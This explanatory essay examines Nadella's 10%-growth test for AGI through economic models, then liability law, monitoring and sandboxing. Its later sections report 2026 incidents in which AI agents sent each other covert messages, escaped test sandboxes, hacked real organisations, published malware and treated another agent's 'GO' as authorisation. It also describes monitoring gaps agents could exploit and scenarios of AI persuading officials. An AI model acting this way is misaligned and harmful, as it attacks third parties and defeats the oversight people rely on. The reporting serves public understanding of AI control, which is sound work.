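An economy can build more machines when it gets richer, but it cannot quickly produce more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, examined what would happen if AI could do the workers' jobs. They write output as:

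Y = A × K^β

K is everything the economy can build, now including AI that replaces workers. A is the level of technology, and β measures how strongly output responds to K. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output.

Some of the output pays for research, which raises A. Ideas get harder to find, so doubling research less than doubles A. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the American economy that implies an exponent of 0.32, so doubling research eventually raises A by about 25%.

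Growth keeps accelerating if 0.32 + β is greater than 1, which means β must exceed 0.68. If β is 0.8, an economy that doubles both its machines and its research produces 2^1.12, or 2.17, times as much. It can then invest more than twice as much as before, so the next doubling takes less time. If β is 0.6, output rises only 1.9-fold and growth gradually slows.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy whose technology never improves. It can still grow by more than 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, if each AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of income that the economy saves. They put the cost at about $15,000, assuming that AI could use computing power as efficiently as the human brain. Saving 20% of income would then be enough.

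This result depends heavily on how much computation it takes to match a brain, which is very uncertain. If it takes ten times as much as assumed, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save all its income. Cheaper hardware could make up the difference in about eight years if prices halve every two and a half years, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu cite. But their original figure of $15,000 per worker does not include the robots AI would need for physical work.

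The research group Epoch AI, where both men worked, later built a more detailed model of this feedback, *GATE* (2025). In the model, spending on chips and research allows AI to do more tasks. This raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. The model's world economy grows during automation at 2 to 20 times the usual rate of about 3%.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported that growth in the model could exceed 20% once AI could do 30% of tasks. They then changed the model so that investors were uncertain, developers could not capture the full value of their research, and displaced workers could not change jobs. With these changes, growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks.

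With its standard settings, however, the model produced growth of 23% in 2027 and implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho considered the growth figure extremely unlikely and could not fully explain the gap between that investment figure and actual investment. The technical paper, also titled *GATE* (2025), gives some likely reasons. For example, the model treats physical and office tasks as differing only in how much computing they require. It also leaves out progress in other technologies, which makes its growth estimates too low. The model is good evidence that the feedback could be powerful, but not that it will happen quickly.

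### How the remaining human tasks could slow growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, used a formula in which every task depends on the others:

Y = A × (average of X^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ is below 0

X is how much of each task the economy gets done. Because ρ is negative, the tasks with the smallest X affect the average most, and they limit total output more the further ρ is below zero.

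In farming, for example, machines made workers enormously more productive, but people did not eat proportionally more. Food became cheap, farming shrank as a share of the economy, and people spent more of their money on services, where productivity had grown less. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. AI could likewise make office work so cheap that growth depends on whatever AI still does badly.

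Automation could therefore go very far without faster growth. Aghion and colleagues describe an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth in that economy can stay steady even as machines come close to doing every task, so it might never reach Nadella's 10% benchmark.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used a simpler method and reached a low estimate. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on each task. About 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, and he assumed that using it would be profitable for about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. If AI cuts the total cost of these tasks by about 15%, productivity rises by 0.046 × 0.15, or about 0.7%, over the decade.

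Acemoglu then lowered the estimate because most of the evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts his estimate at a productivity gain of roughly 0.05% a year and a GDP increase of between 1.1% and 1.6% after ten years.

Acemoglu's multiplication works well for small changes, but the result depends on the numbers he chose. Jones and Tonetti (2026) recount in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of those numbers and estimated a productivity gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's figure. Acemoglu was also estimating the effect over ten years of AI tools like those of 2023. His result gives reason to doubt that such tools would transform the economy, but it cannot show what AGI would do.

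### Half of all tasks become ten times faster

Suppose AI makes half of all tasks ten times faster and does not change the other half. Let ρ be −1, and let output and every X start at 1. If all workers stay on their old tasks, X rises to 10 for half the tasks, and output becomes:

Y = 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1) = 1 / 0.55 = 1.82

Output rises by 82%, far less than tenfold. The arithmetic is the same as for a driver who covers half the distance to work ten times as fast. The trip still takes 55% as long as before, because the other half is no faster.

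Some workers would probably move. If about half of those on the fast tasks switched to the slow ones, output would reach its maximum of 2.31 times the original.

| Speed of the improved half | Output if workers stay | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as fast | 1.82 times | 2.31 times |
| Infinitely fast | 2 times | 4 times |

Moving workers matters most when AI is extremely fast, because the improved tasks then need hardly anyone. In that case, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output is multiplied by f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where f is the fraction of tasks that still need people. With ρ = −1, output rises fourfold if f is one half and 100-fold if it is one tenth, so automating the last few tasks has a much greater effect than automating the first.

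These gains would pass Nadella's test only if they arrived quickly enough. Suppose the world economy would grow at 3% a year without AI, and AI adds the 82%. If the gains take five years to arrive, growth averages about 16% a year and easily passes. If the same technology takes twenty years to produce them, growth averages about 6% and fails. Once the change is complete, growth returns to 3% unless AI keeps improving. Even a 100-fold gain spread over 50 years adds slightly less than 10% a year.

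The value of ρ matters just as much. Erdil and Besiroglu thought values between −1.2 and −0.14 were plausible, based on how easily American companies replace workers with machines. Jones is more pessimistic. In an illustrative calculation that Conversable Economist describes, AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. In the example above, infinitely fast AI doubles output even if nobody changes jobs. For the same formula to give a 19% gain, ρ would have to be about −4.

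Data on past machines may not settle this, because AGI could presumably replace people in more kinds of work than any earlier machine.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Jones and Tonetti tried to base their forecast on history. They estimated that 87% of the productivity growth in American private business from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI makes the whole economy improve as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until income in the model becomes infinite around 2060.

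Infinite income is impossible, so the second result means that the model stops being usable. The historical estimates are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks companies had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that Jones and Tonetti's forecast is too slow. The forecast's fastest case is 13% growth by 2040, but Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% because automation could come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of this disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

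Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared three scenarios for the United States up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published in September. In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. It is 8.3% higher in the substantial scenario and 32% higher in the extreme one. They do not say how likely each scenario is. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers about AI's abilities and use put the economy close to the substantial scenario.

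| Estimate | What it assumes | Result | Reaches 10% growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI tools affect about 5% of tasks | GDP at most 1.6% higher after ten years | No |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | AI takes on a moderate share of office work | GDP 8.3% higher by 2030 | No |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 | 15% growth a year by 2030 | Yes |
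| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | Automation continues as before | 2.5% growth by 2075 | No |
| Potlogea and Ho, with added obstacles | AI can do 40% of all tasks | 12% growth | Yes |

In both cases that reach 10%, AI still cannot do most human work. The extreme scenario does not include rapid progress in robots. By OpenAI's definition, neither economy has AGI, yet both would pass Nadella's test. Relying on growth could therefore lead people to announce AGI too early as well as too late.

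In the extreme scenario, fast growth also leaves many people worse off. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030, and labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Nadella wanted the gains to spread beyond technology companies, but a growth figure does not measure how they are distributed.

### Delays, free services and other causes of growth

Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, and electricity took about another fifty years to transform factories and cities. Computers also took about fifty years to change the economy, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the slides for a February talk (Jones, 2026). Companies had to redesign their work around both inventions.

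Measured productivity can even fall at first. Suppose a hospital spends a year training its staff and rewriting its procedures to use AI. The staff work more hours but treat no more patients, so output per hour drops. The gain appears later, if the new procedures work. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) explains.

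Laws could add to the delay. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short online post, raises the possibility that governments will keep powerful AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation may delay growth, but they doubt that it could do so for several decades when the gains are so large. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial technology at home, but smugglers took both abroad.

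AI may spread faster than electricity did because most offices already have the computers they need. But Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* predicts that any lasting effect of today's language models will take years to appear in data on output or productivity.

GDP also leaves out much of what people gain from free services. Suppose someone stops paying an accountant $200 for tax help and gets equally good help from a free chatbot. GDP falls by $200 at first, although the customer is no worse off. It recovers if the customer buys something else and the accountant finds other work. GDP would also miss much of the value of a longer, healthier life, which could be AI's most important benefit, according to Conversable Economist.

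Causes other than AGI can also raise GDP. Ireland's GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because multinational companies moved valuable assets there on paper. Economies also grow quickly when they recover from a war or a recession. Erdil and Besiroglu account for recoveries by requiring world output to exceed its previous peak by 30% in one year. Nadella could add a similar condition, require fast growth to last several years, and subtract spending on new data centers.

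### What the growth test does well

Nadella's test is hard to cheat because statistics offices measure GDP independently of AI developers. A developer can train a model on questions that resemble a benchmark, but it has no similar way to inflate a country's GDP figures. OpenAI's $100 billion profit threshold, by contrast, would have depended on a forecast of one company's earnings.

The test also measures how much people use AI. A model can get a perfect score on an exam even if few people use it, but it can raise growth to 10% only if large numbers of people and companies do more with it. If the slow tasks that worry Jones do hold back the economy, 10% growth in rich countries would be stronger evidence of AGI, because it would suggest that AI had overcome many of them.

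Passing the test would therefore be much stronger evidence for AGI than failing it would be against it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI already exists. The observer also thinks the chance of rich countries growing at 10% is only 10% if AGI has recently arrived, because of the delay, and 1% if it has not. (All three probabilities are invented.) Growth of 10% should then raise the observer's estimate from 20% to 71%. Ordinary growth should lower it only to about 19%, because the observer expected ordinary growth in either case.

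Nadella is right to want more evidence of AGI than a company's announcement, and sustained economic growth of 10% would strongly support such an announcement. But the absence of such growth is weak evidence that AGI does not exist. Direct tests of what AI can do are still necessary, preferably on tasks the developer has not seen.

### Theorems and software in 2026

AI made rapid progress in mathematics in 2026. In September, OpenAI published a proof that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

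The economy showed no comparable change. According to Conversable Economist in August 2026, new technology had still not lifted American growth above its historical average. The International Monetary Fund's October 2025 forecast for world growth in 2026 was also ordinary, at 3.1%. Korinek and colleagues wrote in September that AI's effects on the labor market had been fairly small, even though its use had grown rapidly. They thought this could mean either that the effects would stay small or that a much larger change was only beginning.

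Productivity in the United States has improved, but not dramatically. *Will AI be the next growth engine?* (2025), by the American technology policy institute ITIF, reports that output per hour grew 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown 1.6% a year since. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) reports that growth picked up to 2% between 2017 and 2024, and that software accounted for half of that. Most of this improvement came before companies used AI agents widely, so AI probably explains little of it.

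The contrast with mathematics shows that AI can surpass the best human experts at very difficult intellectual work while growth looks normal. That does not mean AGI has arrived without showing up in GDP, because proving theorems is a small part of human work, and a proof adds almost nothing to GDP until someone finds a use for it.

Software is one example of how workers' productivity gains can shrink before they reach the wider economy. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

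Bottlenecks could explain the whole gap between the increase in coding and the increase in releases. Suppose coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and the rest of the work, such as deciding what to build and testing it, does not speed up. By the same formula as before, with ρ at −1 and nobody changing tasks, releases would rise by 30% if coding made up about 36% of the work. That share is believable, although programmers may also have written more code that nobody needed.

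The downloads suggest another limit, which is that people have only so much time to use software, even if AI removed every bottleneck in making it. Counting lines of code would greatly overestimate AI's economic effect in this case, which supports Nadella's preference for measuring results.

### Harm could come before growth

Even if economic growth is a useful measure of AI's economic effect, it may be a poor warning of danger. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that people who worry about AI should care most about the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. He thinks this could easily come before growth accelerates.

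His main reason is that growth and loss of control may require different abilities and take different amounts of time. AI can speed up the whole economy only if it is cheap enough to replace many workers and companies build factories and sell new products. One very capable system might be enough to gain political power, even if it costs $1 million a day to run. It might only have to persuade the right officials that its safety measures work and that its critics are paranoid.

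Kokotajlo compares this with European colonial conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until about 1850. Hernán Cortés took about two years to conquer Mexico, less time than many companies need to replace an established competitor.

The comparison is suggestive but limited, as Kokotajlo acknowledges. The conquerors were people with allies and armies, and it is unclear what would play those roles for an AI system. He accepts that the point of no return could come at the same time as faster growth or years after it. In the comments on a forum version of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he agreed that growth in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world growth, but thought most of his argument still held. He makes a good case that there is a reasonable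 chance danger will come before faster growth, which is all his conclusion requires.

Jones reaches a similar conclusion in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), where he argues that bottlenecks slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks. AI has to improve nearly every essential task to make the economy much richer, but someone who wants to do great damage may only have to use it against one of them, for example by hacking the financial system.

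The formula from the worked example shows how large this difference can be. If AI makes 5% of all tasks ten times faster and workers stay on their current tasks, output rises by about 5%. If an attacker uses AI to slow the same tasks to a tenth of their normal speed, output falls by 31%, to 1 / (0.05/0.1 + 0.95), or 69%, of its previous level. Moving workers to the damaged tasks would reduce the loss, but people can rarely do that on the day of an attack.

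The growth models cannot show how likely such an attack is, because Korinek and colleagues explicitly leave catastrophic risks out of their scenarios, including the extreme one.

In his talk, Jones separately estimated how much it would be worth spending to prevent a catastrophe. American policymakers often value preventing one death at about $10 million. By that standard, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, this would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. Jones calls the estimate incomplete because it ignores how well the spending would work. He considers $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, easy to justify. A government could make this calculation without waiting for AI to raise growth, using estimates of the risk and of what its spending would achieve.

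## Nadella's case that law and monitoring will contain the risk, February 2025

Later in the February 2025 interview, Nadella addressed the fear of losing control of AI. He told Patel that the law would keep companies from using AI they could not control, and that engineers could monitor and confine the systems companies did use.

### Why Nadella expected the courts to act first

Patel quoted a line from Nadella's 2017 book about "birthing a new species" whose intelligence might have no upper limits, and asked whether superhuman intelligence would arrive while Nadella was chief executive. Nadella replied that people would first have to be able to trust such a system. He expected the law to limit AI more than anything else, because the law is based on the assumption that humans own property, have rights and are liable for harm.

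In Nadella's account, even the most powerful AI works with authority delegated by a person, so someone has to answer for what it does. Nobody can deploy it until a person promises to cover the cost of any harm it causes, and a sensible company would not make that promise for a system it could not control. He accepted that an AI takeoff, in which AI rapidly improves itself, "may be a real problem", but he thought that before then "the real problem will be in the courts", because no society would let a person escape blame by saying "AI did that."

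Microsoft's treatment of copyright shows how this can work. Since 2023 it has promised to defend business customers if copyright owners sue them over what its Copilot assistants produce, and to pay if the customers lose. Because Microsoft would have to pay, the promise covers only customers who use its content filters.

But companies can release AI without indemnifying anyone. In January 2025, a month before the interview, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model for anyone to download, under a license that disclaims all liability. A victim might still sue whoever ran the model, if they could find that person. Nadella also agreed with Patel that companies could not deploy such powerful systems until the law had worked out who was responsible. Companies were selling agents widely by 2026 without waiting for the law to settle that question.

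### Countries with more permissive laws

Patel objected that a takeoff would not have to happen in America, since one of the world's many societies might have a more accommodating legal system. Nadella conceded that there would be cyber criminals and rogue states, but said the world knew how to deal with them and made them face consequences.

This answered a slightly different question. A country does not have to be a rogue state to be lenient with a technology it wants. In 1957 the United States capped the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at $560 million, because companies were unwilling to build reactors if they faced unlimited claims. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Developers of the most powerful models would have to pay for certain catastrophes even if they had been careful, but only up to a limit, so that insurers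 would be willing to cover them.

Liability can stop an industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts how American makers of vaccines, airplanes and sports equipment struggled to afford insurance in the 1980s, or to get it at all. Cessna stopped making small piston-engine airplanes in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. Congress restricted suits over older planes in 1994, and Cessna started production again. Legislators who expected AI to bring 10% growth or a military advantage would have a much stronger reason to relax the rules.

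Nadella was also too confident about rogue states. North Korea has faced United Nations sanctions since 2006 and still builds nuclear weapons. Governments can make it hard for such a country to train the largest models, since that takes many thousands of advanced chips. They have much less control over a finished model, which is easy to copy.

### When the damage exceeds what a company can pay

Even if every country enforced liability strictly, it would work poorly against the largest risks because those responsible may be unable to pay for the harm. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), using the term "judgment proof" for people or firms that cannot fully pay what they legally owe.

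A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes should choose its spending on safety, x, to make this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) × h

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h is the harm. If the company's assets, y, are smaller than h, it can lose only y, so it minimizes x + p(x) × y and spends too little on preventing accidents.

In an example with invented figures, an AI company has $20 billion in assets and a model that could do $1 trillion of damage. A safety measure costing $200 million would cut the chance of that damage from 1% to 0.5%. The measure is worth $5 billion to society, which is 0.5% of $1 trillion. But it reduces the company's own expected loss by only 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it. A company with $600 billion to lose would buy it, because its expected loss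 would fall by $3 billion. Nadella's argument is therefore more convincing for a company as large as Microsoft than for a startup, though it fails for any company if the accident kills the people who would have sued.

Governments can require companies to carry insurance, so that they pay for a possible disaster in advance through yearly premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the insurance has to be compulsory, since a company has no reason to insure against a debt it could never pay. But according to Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), such a requirement tends to encourage care only if the insurer can observe how careful the company is. Insurers would struggle to judge how careful an AI company is when its own developers cannot fully predict what their model will do.

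In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that courts should make developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. He reasons that most of the expected harm lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. When a smaller accident shows that a developer risked such a disaster, he wants the court to add punitive damages for that risk.

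Suppose a type of failure has a 10% chance each year of causing a $100 million accident and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion a year. Since the smaller accident happens about once a decade, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages each time to make the developer pay that cost. That is 100 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten times the damage or more would be constitutional. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also raises the constitutional problem, and doubts that courts could find smaller accidents that reliably indicate catastrophic risk. It proposes that the government insure against the largest disasters and charge developers according to the risk.

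Weil has also acknowledged that fear of damages could lead companies to eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore allow punitive damages only where the cheapest way to prevent more small accidents would also have reduced the larger danger.

Like Nadella, Weil gives liability a central role. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he disputes three other scholars' view that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. But he thinks the law needs large changes first. These include strict liability, which makes developers pay even if they took reasonable care, and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's notice for one of his talks, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

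### Liability law in the United States and Europe in 2026

Neither the United States nor the European Union has adopted Weil's plan. In the United States, liability for AI still comes mainly from state law on negligence and defective products, and Congress does not appear to have passed a general AI liability law. One state, California, has made Nadella's prediction a rule. Since January 1, 2026, companies that develop, modify or use AI cannot defend themselves there by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

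The victim still has to prove the rest of the case. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that this takes technical expertise and expensive access to the company's records. Most suits also end in dismissal or a settlement, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, so they create few precedents. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. By then Character.AI had barred minors from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, so lawsuits and public anger probably changed its product without a verdict.

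The excuse that "AI did that" may work better in criminal law. The main federal law against hacking punishes people who break into a computer intentionally. If an AI agent broke in without any employee intending it, prosecutors would probably have trouble convicting anyone under that law.

In the same month as Nadella's interview, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. A revised directive on defective products remains in place and covers products sold after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to prove that the developer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or its role in the harm excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume part of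 what the person would otherwise have to prove.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it does not help companies that AI has harmed. It also exempts a developer that never put the product on the market or into service. If a model does damage while its developer is still testing it, the directive would usually not apply, and the victim would have to rely on other national law.

### Whether voters would refuse to let workers lose out

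Nadella's case on control also included his point that a stable democracy needs a return on labor. He told Patel that this need was another "rate limiter" on how far companies could deploy AI.

Voters do react when jobs disappear, but often late. The United States lost about a third of its manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2010, partly to machines and partly to imports, but the tariffs meant to bring them back began in 2018. Concern about wages also does little to restrain AI that replaces few workers. A company could use a model only for its own AI research, where a takeoff would probably start, and most voters would not notice any change in the job market.

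### Monitoring, sandboxes and limits on scope

Patel also asked how Microsoft would keep control of far more capable agents. He reminded Nadella of Sydney, the personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 had urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Patel found this funny in a chatbot but thought it would not be funny in large groups of agents that might coordinate and work for months.

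Nadella said Microsoft would set aside computing power for alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend. He considered it even more important to monitor AI while it runs, as companies already monitor ordinary software for cyberattacks. He wanted to deploy AI where Microsoft could control its scope and scale, as it had with Sydney by limiting each conversation to five questions at first. He also said the company would have to take on liability of its own.

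These measures could protect many more systems than Smith's safety brakes, which were only for critical infrastructure, but Nadella did not propose requiring them by law. He also did not say how much computing power alignment would get. Promises to devote computing power to alignment are easy to drop. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence, but it dissolved the team responsible less than a year later.

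Patel then asked what minimum assurance Nadella would want before an agent did weeks of work inside a large company. Nadella said he would be especially careful about giving AI a physical body. For software, a company might want a guarantee that the agent stayed in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what it can reach or change.

Patel objected that "we already have it out of the sandbox", since AI could search the web. Nadella answered that engineers could still control what an agent did there. A company could let an agent write code that runs briefly to produce an answer and then disappears, but not let it release code "out into the world". This is a good distinction, but the company has to be able to enforce it.

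### The agents that left their tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes and hacked another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to a research model that the company did not intend to release. During training in May, agents without internet access began leaving each other messages in an internal service for installing software. By May 26, one had used the service to reach the internet.

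An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the managers who responded to an outage in early July did not know how the agents were communicating. Engineers rebuilt the service, and by July 8 the agents had found new ways to use it. During a test of their hacking skills, the agents looked for answers and broke into dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security system raised its alarm on July 19, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents the next day.

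OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand. The agents got out by combining flaws nobody had known about, so the kind of guarantee Nadella wanted was not available. A test can show that engineers have fixed the flaws they know of, but a sufficiently capable agent may find another.

One exchange also shows a problem with Nadella's idea of delegated authority. An agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and waited. Another agent then posted "GO", and the first treated this as permission. No person had delegated authority to attack Hugging Face. A court could still hold OpenAI responsible, which is the purpose of Nadella's principle, but legal responsibility did not give anyone control of the agents at the time.

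The evidence on monitoring is more favorable to Nadella. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. When it tried its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to get better at detecting such behavior. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in a similar test.

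Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organizations during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company running the test environment had left them connected, so they did not have to break out. One model recognized that its target was real and continued anyway, while a newer one stopped.

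These incidents are also evidence against assuming that someone will notice. Anthropic found all three in late July, though the earliest dated from April, and the two victims it could reach had not detected anything. Its search of 141,006 test runs turned out to have missed some records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January. The company later scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

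In one of the incidents, Claude published malicious software in a public code library, where it remained for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Nadella had wanted engineers to prevent this. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior, but it had turned them off to measure what the model could do.

An incident at the British government's AI Security Institute is closer to Patel's objection, because the institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access. In 9 of 43 test runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. OpenAI revealed further escapes of its own on the day of the institute's disclosure, according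 to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026).

These agents were all in tests and had no physical bodies, so neither Nadella's caution about robots nor a customer's demand for indemnity would have stopped them. Companies also use agents for their own work before selling them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluation group METR considered whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission. METR judged that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to do so.

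### METR's findings on company monitoring

METR later tested OpenAI's monitoring directly. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters story from October, reported several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of recent actions. The researchers estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the relevant agent activity inside OpenAI was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting safeguards in use, but METR had not checked the fixes.

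A monitor that covers 94% of agents' activity has a chance to catch most of their mistakes if those happen at random, but an agent trying to avoid the monitor could do all its harmful work in the other 6%. Nadella's comparison with cybersecurity is useful here because security teams already assume that an attacker will look for the unguarded route, although they do not usually have to assume this of the software they are protecting.

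METR also reviewed Anthropic's account of the risk of misalignment, which means AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, though it removed nothing. Reviewers who see only a company's own account cannot check whether its monitoring works as described, so a court or an insurer could not safely rely on such a review alone.

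A further review in November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), used extensive non-public data from Anthropic to examine AI's ability to speed up AI research, which could lead to a takeoff. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This does not mean a takeoff had begun, but it weakens Nadella's assumption that courts have plenty of time to deal with AI before one, since a lawsuit can easily take longer than the gap between two generations of models.

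### When companies stopped or waited

Better evidence supports Nadella's broader claim that companies cannot keep releasing harmful systems without losing public support. Microsoft postponed Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots of a user's activity, in June 2024 after security researchers criticized it.

The 2026 incidents led to more expensive delays. OpenAI paused part of the training for its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August, at what it called "significant cost". Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the day it found the first suspicious records.

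Public pressure probably contributed. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, was among those asking for a fuller account. OpenAI published a technical report a month later. On September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the incidents at a Senate subcommittee hearing on "Rogue AI". He told senators that they needed reliable information about what AI systems had actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Smith also cited the incidents in December when he asked for the government to have the power to halt dangerous models.

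The companies could react this way because the damage was limited and they survived it. They were also free to decide how much to stop and for how long. No court had ordered OpenAI's pause, and some of the research was already resuming when the company described the pause in August.

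## Nadella turns to concentration of power and human control, June to December 2026

In November 2025 Nadella said that a single model learning every job would mean "game set match" for everyone else, but he did not expect it to happen. By June 2026 he was warning companies about a similar outcome. By September he also supported slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up.

### The June warning about a few models

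On June 14 Nadella published a long post about the future of companies in an economy that depends on AI. He feared "a small number of AI systems capturing all the economic returns" while the knowledge of whole industries became a cheap commodity, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of a small number of AI systems*. The Miami Herald explained that he divided a company's value into human capital, which is its employees' knowledge and relationships, and "token capital", which is the AI systems it builds and owns.

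An insurance company whose staff have learned over thirty years to spot inflated repair bills could lose that knowledge in this way. The staff start using an outside developer's model to check claims, and they correct its mistakes. If the developer trains its next model on those corrections, every insurer that rents the model benefits, including a new one that has never handled a claim. Nadella wanted each company to own its "learning loop" instead. The insurer would keep the corrections and use them to improve a model it controls.

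He also wrote that if only a few models took all the value, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it" (quoted in Battelle Media, *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?*, 2026). In Davos in January he had warned that the public would turn against AI if it was not useful enough, but now he was worried that AI would be so useful that its developers could keep most of the gains. Later that month, *Satya Nadella says AI should benefit everyone* (Okemwa, 2026) reported that he had again objected, this time to a few powerful firms "eating up the economy".

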